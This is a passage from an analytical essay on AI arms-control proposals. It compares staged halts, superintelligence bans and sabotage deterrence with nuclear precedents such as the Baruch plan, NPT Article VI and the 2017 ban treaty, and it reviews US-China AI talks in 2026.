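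The test is also unfinished. Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they require a pause if the institutes determine that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. Today's methods probably could not show whether many models were safe or dangerous. The paper quotes Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A drafter would have to state what happens when neither can be shown, and a pause by default would be a much heavier obligation than a pause on proof of danger.

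A numerical limit would help only if someone could measure the risk. The essay in TIME gives the example of a 0.002% chance per year of losing control, which it describes as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper cites an American goal of keeping the chance of serious damage to a reactor core below 0.01% a year, which is five times as high. Engineers can estimate such figures from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there is no comparable record for AI escaping control. A commenter on Otto's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), a forum post of the essay, objected that it left the crucial details for the institutes to work out later.

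### Six stages towards a halt

Scher and colleagues support an immediate halt, but they have also sketched a gradual route to one. An appendix to their draft agreement sets out six stages, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | What the United States and China would do | Limits on building AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; begin tracking chips | None |
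| 2 | Exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems; give notice of large training runs | None |
| 3 | Negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used | Under negotiation |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect with other states | In force |
| 5 | Work on the problems that make ASI unsafe | In force, adapted as conditions change |
| 6 | Build ASI using the solutions found | Loosened enough to allow it |

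The NPT required the countries without the weapon to act first. Under this approach, the two leading countries would start by being transparent with each other, and other countries would join later using the same reporting forms. In the second stage, Scher and colleagues would also have countries pool resources, so that those without advanced AI could benefit from it without paying for their own programme.

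The early stages would make the later ones quicker. Scher and colleagues would have officials begin monitoring every cluster larger than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the day the agreement took force, and every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth day. Governments could manage that only if they had already been tracking chips. But the appendix gives no dates for the stages and no test for moving from one to the next. Companies could train larger models throughout the first three stages, and the draft would then exempt those as existing models.

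### Controls first or destruction first

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on the order of the steps. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Goldschmidt puts its stock at about half a dozen bombs. The United Nations had set up a commission to eliminate atomic weapons and prevent cheating, and had told it to work in separate stages.

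The American plan began with controls. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. The United States would hand over its technical knowledge, then its plants and nuclear material, and only at the end its weapons laboratories and bombs. One of the authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium. Goldschmidt points out that foreign staff would therefore have been working inside the Soviet Union long before the United States had to give up any bombs.

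Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate system of control was in "effective operation". He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Baruch wanted the authority's charter to fix the stages, or at least a way of moving between them, but he gave no dates and did not say who would decide when the controls were adequate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the authority would first have to ensure that no other state could build the bomb.

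Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of ratifying the treaty. Within six months, each government would pass laws to punish violations by its own people. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Gromyko said that measures to ensure compliance should be considered only after the ban had taken effect.

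The first step each side wanted would have removed what the other relied on for protection. The United States was cutting its conventional forces and counted on its atomic bombs to deter the large Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union counted on keeping the locations of its factories and military sites secret to protect them from bombing. Either concession would also have been hard to reverse if the other side stopped cooperating, since foreign inspectors would still know where the factories were.

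The Soviet position softened over time. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection in November 1946. In June 1947 Gromyko offered regular inspections of mines and nuclear plants, with special investigations of suspected breaches. But he still insisted that the ban take effect before the treaty on inspections was concluded. The Western majority rejected the offer in April 1948.

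A better sequence might not have saved the talks. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Although staging can help two governments that want an agreement but fear being cheated, it cannot do much when one of them is determined to have the weapon.

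An AI treaty could face the same problem. China might refuse to reveal its data centres while American companies pulled further ahead, and the United States might refuse to stop training until it had seen those centres. The second stage that Scher and colleagues describe partly avoids this because both governments would disclose similar information at the same time, though the exchange would still be uneven if one of them had more to hide.

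### Whether the second stage comes

The main objection to limiting spread first is that the leading countries may never reduce anything, because they would already have what they wanted. Other countries would have little left to bargain with once they had closed their programmes and accepted inspections, and the leaders' advantage might have grown by then. Governments still disagree about whether the nuclear powers have honoured Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A trigger for reductions could also fail if a government pressured its own institute or disputed the result just when a new model looked most valuable.

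Supporters can reply that waiting for a complete bargain may produce nothing. Goldschmidt, who helped to reject the Soviet offer, later wondered whether the West had missed a unique chance. He doubted that the United States or the Soviet Union would have renounced the bomb in 1948, but he thought more advanced talks might have led to a treaty that left only those two countries with nuclear weapons, in numbers small enough to eliminate later. He called the decision a case of "the better being the enemy of the good". This is a guess about what might have happened, but arsenals did grow to tens of thousands of weapons without such a treaty.

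They can also reply that drafters know Article VI is weak and can write a firmer obligation. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for a framework convention, a broad treaty whose members agree the details in later protocols. To keep the later steps from being delayed, the treaty would list the likely protocols at the start and set timelines for negotiating them. That is better than an open-ended promise, although a deadline for talks can pass without a result. A trigger is firmer still, because leaders would already have agreed to the pause and would only have to carry it out.

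A trigger would answer the objection only if no leading state were the sole judge of its own models. A joint panel could make the decision, and development would pause until the panel cleared the model. The treaty could also release the abstaining countries from their promises if the leading states ignored a finding. But releasing them would spread the technology the treaty was meant to contain, so the leading states might not believe the threat.

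## The case for a prohibition that does not wait for the leading states

A binding halt and a staged treaty both need the leading states to sign at the start. Countries without the technology could instead outlaw it among themselves now and let the leading states join later. Supporters hope that a ban will make the technology harder to defend in public, finance and share with allies, until the leading states are worse off staying out than joining.

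### How the nuclear ban works

The main model is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a majority of the world's countries adopted in 2017, many of them frustrated by how little disarmament Article VI of the NPT had produced. All the nuclear-armed states and most NATO members boycotted the talks, according to *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the American security organisation NTI. The treaty took effect in January 2021. It needed ratification by any fifty states, so no single country could delay it, whereas any one of 44 countries can delay the nuclear test ban.

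The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) forbids members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not host another country's weapons or help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. These rules are the same for every member, unlike those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. One is to destroy its weapons first, in which case an international authority checks that it has ended its weapons programme irreversibly. The state must also bring an inspection agreement with the IAEA into force within 18 months of joining, covering both declared material and undeclared nuclear activities.

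Alternatively, the state can join first and destroy its weapons afterwards. It must take them out of operation immediately and, within 60 days, submit a "legally binding, time-bound plan" for destroying them and closing or converting related facilities. The authority negotiates the plan with the state, and the other members approve it. The treaty left the deadline to the first meeting of members, which set a maximum of ten years, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*.

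The second route is an obligation of result, which is much firmer than a promise to negotiate. But a government considering the treaty cannot tell from the text who would inspect its arsenal. Members must designate an authority to do this, and if they have not done so when a nuclear-armed state joins, the UN Secretary-General must call a special meeting.

No nuclear-armed state has tried either route. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the treaty had 75 members by its first review conference in late 2026, and that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Because those nine have not joined the treaty, it does not oblige them to disarm.

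### Whether stigma works

Supporters accept that the treaty removes no weapons by itself. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* describes the treaty as helping to delegitimise nuclear weapons and strengthening the norm against their use. To have a practical effect, that stigma would have to change what banks, nuclear-armed governments or their allies do.

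The best evidence for an effect on finance is in the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), a yearly report by Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the ban. It cites a count of banks, pension funds and other institutions with significant investments in 24 companies that make nuclear weapons. The number fell from 287 to 260 in a year, about 9%, and has fallen every year since the treaty took effect. The decline is consistent with stigma, but the count measures institutions rather than money, and investors may have had other reasons to leave. European policy also moved the other way in December 2025, when the European Commission approved rules that allow investments in defence companies, including those involved in nuclear weapons, to qualify as socially responsible.

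There is less evidence that the treaty has influenced the allies of nuclear-armed states. Norwegian People's Aid counts 33 countries that rely on another state's nuclear weapons for protection, and finds that all of them helped to sustain those weapons in 2025 in ways the treaty forbids its members. Some sent observers to the first two meetings of members, but none of the 31 that vote against the treaty at the UN attended the third, in March 2025. The organisation links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe.

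The nuclear-armed states have not reduced their usable arsenals either. The same report puts the number of warheads available for use at 9,272 in 2017, when countries adopted the treaty, and 9,745 at the start of 2026. The treaty did not cause this increase, and the arsenals might have grown faster without it. But an organisation that supports the ban has found no disarmament initiative under way in any nuclear-armed state.

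Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, does see an effect on the nuclear powers. She pointed out that, around the time of the review conference, Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France expanded compensation for victims of its own tests. Both measures concern past tests rather than present weapons.

The treaty may have had more influence on Kazakhstan, a member that leases Russia a missile test site. In April 2024 Russia test-fired a long-range missile at the site, and Norwegian People's Aid judged that Kazakhstan had broken the treaty by assisting. Russia does not appear to have fired another such missile there in 2025, and it has been building a site on its own territory that could replace the Kazakh one. The ban may have contributed to moving the tests, but it has not ended them.

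Supporters can also point to the ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, describe how some states began separate talks in 2007 because any country could block agreement in the existing forum. These states committed to a goal before the talks started, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons. Wan and colleagues believe that the norm has damaged the reputations of states that use the weapons, though they do not measure the damage. Such treaties can also lose members, as the similar ban on landmines did when several European states left.

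### Banning something before anyone has it

States give up less if they ban a weapon before any of them has it. A state without the weapon loses only the option of having it, while a state that has it has already paid for it, trained people to use it and made plans that depend on it. A state that has the weapon may also fear that a rival will keep some in secret. If nobody has it yet, governments also don't know which of them would gain most from it, so each has less reason to hold out.

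In 1995, when no army was relying on blinding lasers, governments banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. They did this through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that "cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects" (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Several countries had worked on such lasers, and a Chinese company was advertising one. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol.

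States gave up little under the protocol. Their armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide weapons, even if one accidentally blinded someone. The text also does not expressly forbid making or owning a blinding laser. A ban on a whole class of military lasers would have been much harder to agree on.

Biologists are now trying to do something similar with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, which could spread with little to stop it. They called on researchers not to create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and estimated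 that the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

Scientists can renounce mirror bacteria with little sacrifice because no industry or army depends on them, but that may change. Individual mirror molecules could make useful medicines, since the body breaks them down slowly, and each improvement in making them leaves fewer steps to making a whole organism. A ban will no longer be easy once many laboratories are able to make one, even if none has yet done so.

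The blinding laser protocol and the warnings about mirror bacteria support banning a technology early, but not without those leading its development. The main military powers accepted the protocol, and some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had been working towards them. The bans on nuclear weapons and cluster munitions went ahead without the largest military powers, which kept their weapons.

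### Autonomous weapons

Governments are close to losing the chance to ban autonomous weapons early. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human involvement. Activists say armed drones able to do this have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed such weapons for more than a decade.

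The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating new rules. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the 128 members instead agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, and that a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

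The result did not reflect the balance of opinion, because the convention works by consensus and one objection is enough to block a decision. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

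The majority could leave the forum and write its own treaty, as it did for cluster munitions. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the talks. Wan and colleagues also recommend this, because they want states to act before autonomous weapons become so embedded in military planning that no government can risk limiting them. They concede that the treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers. It would set a standard for its members and give companies in those countries a reason to stop supplying parts, but the countries now developing the most advanced systems would lose very little.

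### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would seem to be a renunciation like the one on blinding lasers. The October 2025 letter that Bannon and Rice signed calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is a loose condition for relaxing the ban. The letter does not specify which states should go first or how anyone would recognise superintelligence while a company was still building it.

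A month earlier, a group that included Nobel laureates and former heads of state had published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never use it for, and to make the limits enforceable. It suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice to governments. A narrow limit like this resembles the laser protocol and would require the leading states to give up little. A ban on superintelligence would require them to give up far more, because it would be credible only if it also restricted current training runs.

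Other proposals would start with middle powers, meaning countries with some economic and diplomatic weight but no leading AI companies. These countries would ban superintelligence among themselves, check one another's compliance and put pressure on any state that pursued it. A ban treaty could then be ready for the United States and China to join if an accident or a near miss changed their minds.

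### The two states that matter most

The weak point of all these plans is that the most advanced AI is in two countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites Kissinger and Allison, who call China the only AI superpower other than the United States. Finke, designing an exit from an AI agreement, simply assumes that China and all NATO members have signed. A treaty among 190 countries that left out the United States and China would fail in its main purpose as soon as either built superintelligence.

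The ban would still have some use. It could keep a third country from catching up while the leaders negotiated, and make a later agreement between them easier to enforce. It could also affect the private companies that, as Kissinger and Allison point out, are driving AI. These companies have customers and staff abroad, so they may be more sensitive to a foreign ban than a government nuclear weapons laboratory would be. Member states could refuse to buy from any company that was trying to build superintelligence, although they would lose access to that company's useful products.

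Stigma may also weaken as AI improves. Finke expects that when nobody can enforce an AI agreement, states will keep it mainly to protect their reputations. But reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, and he is unsure whether they will. A state that expected superintelligence to make it far richer and stronger might accept several years of disapproval.

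Middle powers have leverage that the members of the nuclear ban lacked. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan produces most AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow the growth of computing power in both leading states. But the chips already installed would keep working. ASML's machines also contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they would risk their security by enforcing the ban. A boycott on that scale would be a severe economic conflict, and governments seem unlikely to start one unless they are already convinced of the danger.

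The other difficulty is time. The nuclear ban has gained members for nine years without attracting one nuclear-armed state. Supporters can reasonably say that norms take decades to spread, but a ban on superintelligence may need to work sooner than that.

If the leaders decided to join, an AI treaty could borrow the order of steps in Article 4. A joining state would stop its largest training runs immediately, as a nuclear-armed state must take its warheads out of operation, and would then have a fixed period to deal with its chips and models. Ten years would be too long, because if the computing needed for a task kept falling by a factor of three each year, a task that took 59,000 chips at the start would take one chip at the end (3^10 is about 59,000). That trend may not last, but it would be safer to set a deadline in months and to name the inspecting body in the treaty before the first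 leading state has to decide whether to join.

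## The case against disarmament clauses for AI

Many officials and analysts doubt that the leading states should ever be asked to make that decision. Some oppose any international control of AI. Others want the United States and China to talk, but think a demand for reductions would fail or backfire. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

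At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to the American broadcaster VOA. Critics of disarmament clauses make four separate arguments, some of which would rule out much more than others.

### The price of limiting a general-purpose technology

While scrapping a missile removes only a weapon, limiting AI training also holds back tools that hospitals, banks and factories could use. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observes that nuclear weapons belong only to military security, whereas AI is "a socially all-encompassing technology". He expects AI to improve healthcare and green energy, and to help poor regions because much of it is easy to copy once someone has paid to develop it.

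Nuclear weapons and AI also have different owners. Governments build nuclear weapons and keep them locked up, but private companies build AI, and McNamara notes that Washington has less control over them. A duty to cut back would therefore cost investors and customers money. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

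The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals by purpose, an approach that works poorly for superintelligence. Under the convention, a factory can use a chemical that an army may not put in a shell. But if nobody could control superintelligence, a system built to discover medicines might be as dangerous as one built for war, and a treaty would have to restrict the civilian work itself.

This is a good argument against a broad cap but a weak one against narrow duties, such as keeping AI away from the launch of nuclear weapons. Whether a broad cap is worth its drawbacks depends on the size of the danger, which the two sides dispute.

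### Unequal sacrifice

The same limit can hurt one country much more than another. If American and Chinese companies all had to stop at the same low cap, the United States would lose its lead, while China would lose only the chance to catch up. Trump made this point in September 2026: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more and said the Chinese "want to stop our progress", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His estimate of the lead is longer than Finke's.

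American negotiators also fear a bad bargain. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Chinese officials obtain easier terms by pleading that their country is behind, and it cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization as a deal that Washington came to regret. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newspaper that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. A low cap would restrict American companies more, because they have more money and are better able to exceed it.

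Chinese officials see China as the likely loser from such clauses. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that they view American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise (Catherine Thorbecke, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, The Korea Times). They have grounds for suspicion, since the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

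Xi Jinping objects to rules that put one country's security above that of others, but the Chinese government does not oppose international rules in general. In November 2025, Xi promoted a world organisation for AI that could set them (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*).

Both governments could be right about their losses, because which one loses more depends on the level of the cap. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, while a much lower cap would remove most of it. Disarmament-style obligations usually set the lower kind of cap, so this argument applies especially to them.

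Countries with a lead in arms have sometimes agreed to give up more than their rivals. The American secretary of state opened the Washington naval conference in 1921 by offering to scrap 30 large warships, including some still under construction, although his country could probably have outbuilt its rivals. But Congress was glad to avoid the expense of battleships, whereas AI companies expect to make huge profits from AI.

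The argument also depends on the lead being worth having. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said in November. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI. If supporters of a halt are right about the danger, the lead is worth much less than he thinks.

### An advantage for cheats

If two governments promise to stop and one continues in secret, the honest one falls behind without knowing it. A government that would like both to stop may therefore refuse to sign unless it can check that the other has stopped. Sheehan says many Americans in the field cannot believe that China is not pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can. They wonder whether its stated interest in practical applications is a cover for a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere".

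Developers can also gain from a rival's work without training at the same scale. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to reproduce American models cheaply by training on their answers. It did not claim that the Chinese government had approved this. A cap on training might not restrict such copying, and the country that had paid for the original model would lose its investment as well as its lead.

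Which obligations this argument rules out depends on what inspectors could confirm about AI. It is strongest against a ban on research, which can continue in a small office, and weakest against a duty to close a large data centre. Inspection also has a disadvantage for the inspected country. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials say the talks between the two countries would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to disclose less.

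### The damage from a failed promise

Some analysts prefer modest agreements because a more ambitious one might collapse. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council staffer, told VOA that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. Thorbecke opposes any "package deal" and wants safety talks kept separate from tariffs and chip sales. If they were linked, a dispute over tariffs could also end cooperation on safety.

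Governments that had closed programmes in reliance on a broken promise would also feel cheated and might refuse the next offer, and the public might assume for years that someone was dealing with the danger. The nuclear record partly supports this concern, since anger over unmet disarmament promises helped to produce the ban treaty of 2017. Yet McNamara points out that the NPT has endured while several American-Russian treaties have collapsed. The NPT survived even though its disarmament promise was vaguer and more disputed than the exact numbers in those treaties, so disappointment over a large promise does not always destroy the treaty that contains it.

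### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far chosen small measures. Their first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and raised export controls instead. That November, Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

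The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the American and Chinese governments. In May they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua (2026), *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, with chip export controls left out of the discussion (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

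| Date | What they announced | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Restraint in one use of AI, without inspections |
| May 2026 | A dialogue between governments | Meetings |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and another meeting by November | Creating the channel and meeting again |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and, in the American account, human involvement in military decisions | Nothing in writing |

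The September channel has no published definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would qualify or what notice each government would owe the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

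The November meeting produced a broader statement with even less detail. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays remarks by Xi from Xinhua, in which he says AI should remain "under human control" but does not mention armed forces.

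Nobody has explained what human involvement would mean. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that a commander could approve a whole operation or every strike. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" that day, but gave no content or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

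None of this is yet a disarmament-style obligation. The September measures come closest to an obligation of conduct, but the two governments described them in separate summaries and signed no AI treaty. The November understanding could become a disarmament-style obligation if it made an army stop using a system it already had. International law does not require every agreement to be in writing, and the Vienna Convention, though it covers only written treaties, leaves open the possibility that an oral agreement binds. But both governments would need to have intended to bind themselves, and the Chinese account does not mention the promise.

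### Visibility in place of limits

Thorbecke proposes that each government learn what the other fears about AI and how it is responding. She quotes Sheehan's warning that leaders will otherwise assume their rival is ignoring safety in a race for the most powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release fits this approach. Neither country would have to give up any capability, which removes most of the dispute over which side sacrifices more.

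Governments can exchange safety test results only if someone has recorded them. Thorbecke cites a count by Concordia AI, a research group, in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported such results with any release in the past year. Governments would have to require domestic testing before they could usefully exchange results.

McNamara suggests a Cold War method in which one power takes a small voluntary step and invites its rivals to match it. He thinks the European Union might begin, since it is behind in AI and has more to gain from a slower race. But because it is behind, its restraint would put little pressure on the United States or China. A step by either of them would matter more. Even then, openness alone would not stop AI development, and a government that learned its rival was close to a breakthrough might speed up.

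### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments could also restrain one another by threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that any great power would sabotage an AI project that could let a rival dominate it, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage such projects. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

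The threats would escalate from spying on the rival's project to secretly damaging its training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and, as a last resort, to bombing them. Under the plan, governments would also make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities. The plan appeals to anyone persuaded by the four arguments above because it needs no treaty and no initial reduction.

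Critics of deterrence by sabotage doubt that it would work like nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), questioned whether a government would notice the decisive AI project in time or could be confident of stopping it. Abecassis, one of the MIRI drafters, argued in another 2025 paper that the threat would need a much clearer threshold, set well before AI could rapidly improve itself. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since a company can keep copies of a model elsewhere. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war.

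Defenders of sabotage can answer that large data centres are hard to hide and that AI companies leak information, but both facts would also help governments verify a treaty. A government that knows enough about a rival's project to decide when to attack it also knows much of what it would need to check whether the rival is keeping a promise. If it knows too little, it may attack because of a false alarm. Relying on sabotage therefore still leaves the problem of detecting cheating, and it makes mistakes more dangerous.

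Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since raised a different worry. In an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted by VOA, he wrote that he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over systems vastly more capable than people. Deterrence might keep one country from dominating another, but it would not make those systems safe.

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

People who want reductions can accept modest measures as a start. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. The Washington-Moscow hotline is a fair case to check this against, since journalists have compared the AI channel to it.

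The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a teletype hotline in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, their messages had taken hours to arrive. Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The hotline was also useful in itself. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders why American aircraft were flying towards the area.

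The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles in December 1987, more than 24 years after the hotline agreement. In between, the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads to about 40,000. It is hard to show that the hotline agreement led to the 1987 treaty. The Cuban missile crisis probably encouraged both 1963 agreements, and the 1987 treaty owed much to a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Countries negotiating over AI might not have 24 years to move from a first small agreement to reductions.

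A 1971 agreement supplemented the hotline with a firmer duty. Each government had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An AI agreement could impose the same duty when AI agents from one country break into important computers in the other, which is already plausible. It would need to define such incidents and set a notification deadline in hours. Sceptics could accept this clause because neither country would give up any capability. If drafters also want reductions, the agreement would have to set a date for negotiating them, because the hotline gives little reason to expect that reductions will follow by themselves.

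## Whether a duty to negotiate disarmament binds anyone

A promise to negotiate is the easiest disarmament clause for a leading state to accept, because the state keeps what it has in the meantime. Article VI of the NPT is the best test of such a promise. It took effect in 1970, and under the Vienna Convention's rule of good faith it legally binds all 191 members, including the five nuclear-weapon states. But lawyers disagree about what a member must do to comply, and no international court has decided whether a particular state has complied.

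### What the words require

Article VI is a single sentence, and most of the disputes over it turn on a few words.

| Words | What is clear | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| "Each of the Parties to the Treaty" | Every member has the duty, with or without nuclear weapons | What a state without them should do |
| "undertakes to pursue negotiations" | A state must seek talks | Whether the talks must start, or end in agreement |
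| "in good faith" | Going through the motions is not enough | How anyone would prove bad faith |
| "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" | Ending the arms race is urgent | When an "early date" has passed |
| "and to nuclear disarmament" | Disarmament is a goal in its own right | Any timing at all |
| "a treaty on general and complete disarmament" | Talks must cover other weapons too | Whether nuclear disarmament can wait for this treaty |

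The most important word in Article VI is "pursue". Christopher Ford, then an American non-proliferation official, makes the fullest case for a narrow reading in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). He points out that the drafters wrote plain commands elsewhere in the treaty, such as the rule that states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, and could have written a duty to reach agreement just as plainly if they had wanted one. He adds that a government can pursue talks that never begin because its rivals refuse to take part. On his reading, even a complete lack of negotiations doesn't prove that any one state is in breach.

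In 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treated the verb "undertakes" in the Genocide Convention as a binding promise, more than a statement of intentions. Article VI uses the same verb, so a government that never sought talks would break the article even on the narrow reading.

The last phrase in the table, "general and complete disarmament", has caused a separate argument. It means cutting every country's armed forces to roughly what it needs to keep order at home. The NPT's preamble expects states to eliminate nuclear weapons under such a treaty, so Ford concludes that the nuclear powers need not eliminate theirs until every other country disarms too. That could postpone elimination forever. But Article VI lists nuclear disarmament separately, and Ford accepts that nothing in the preamble prevents it from coming first.

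### How the wording became so loose

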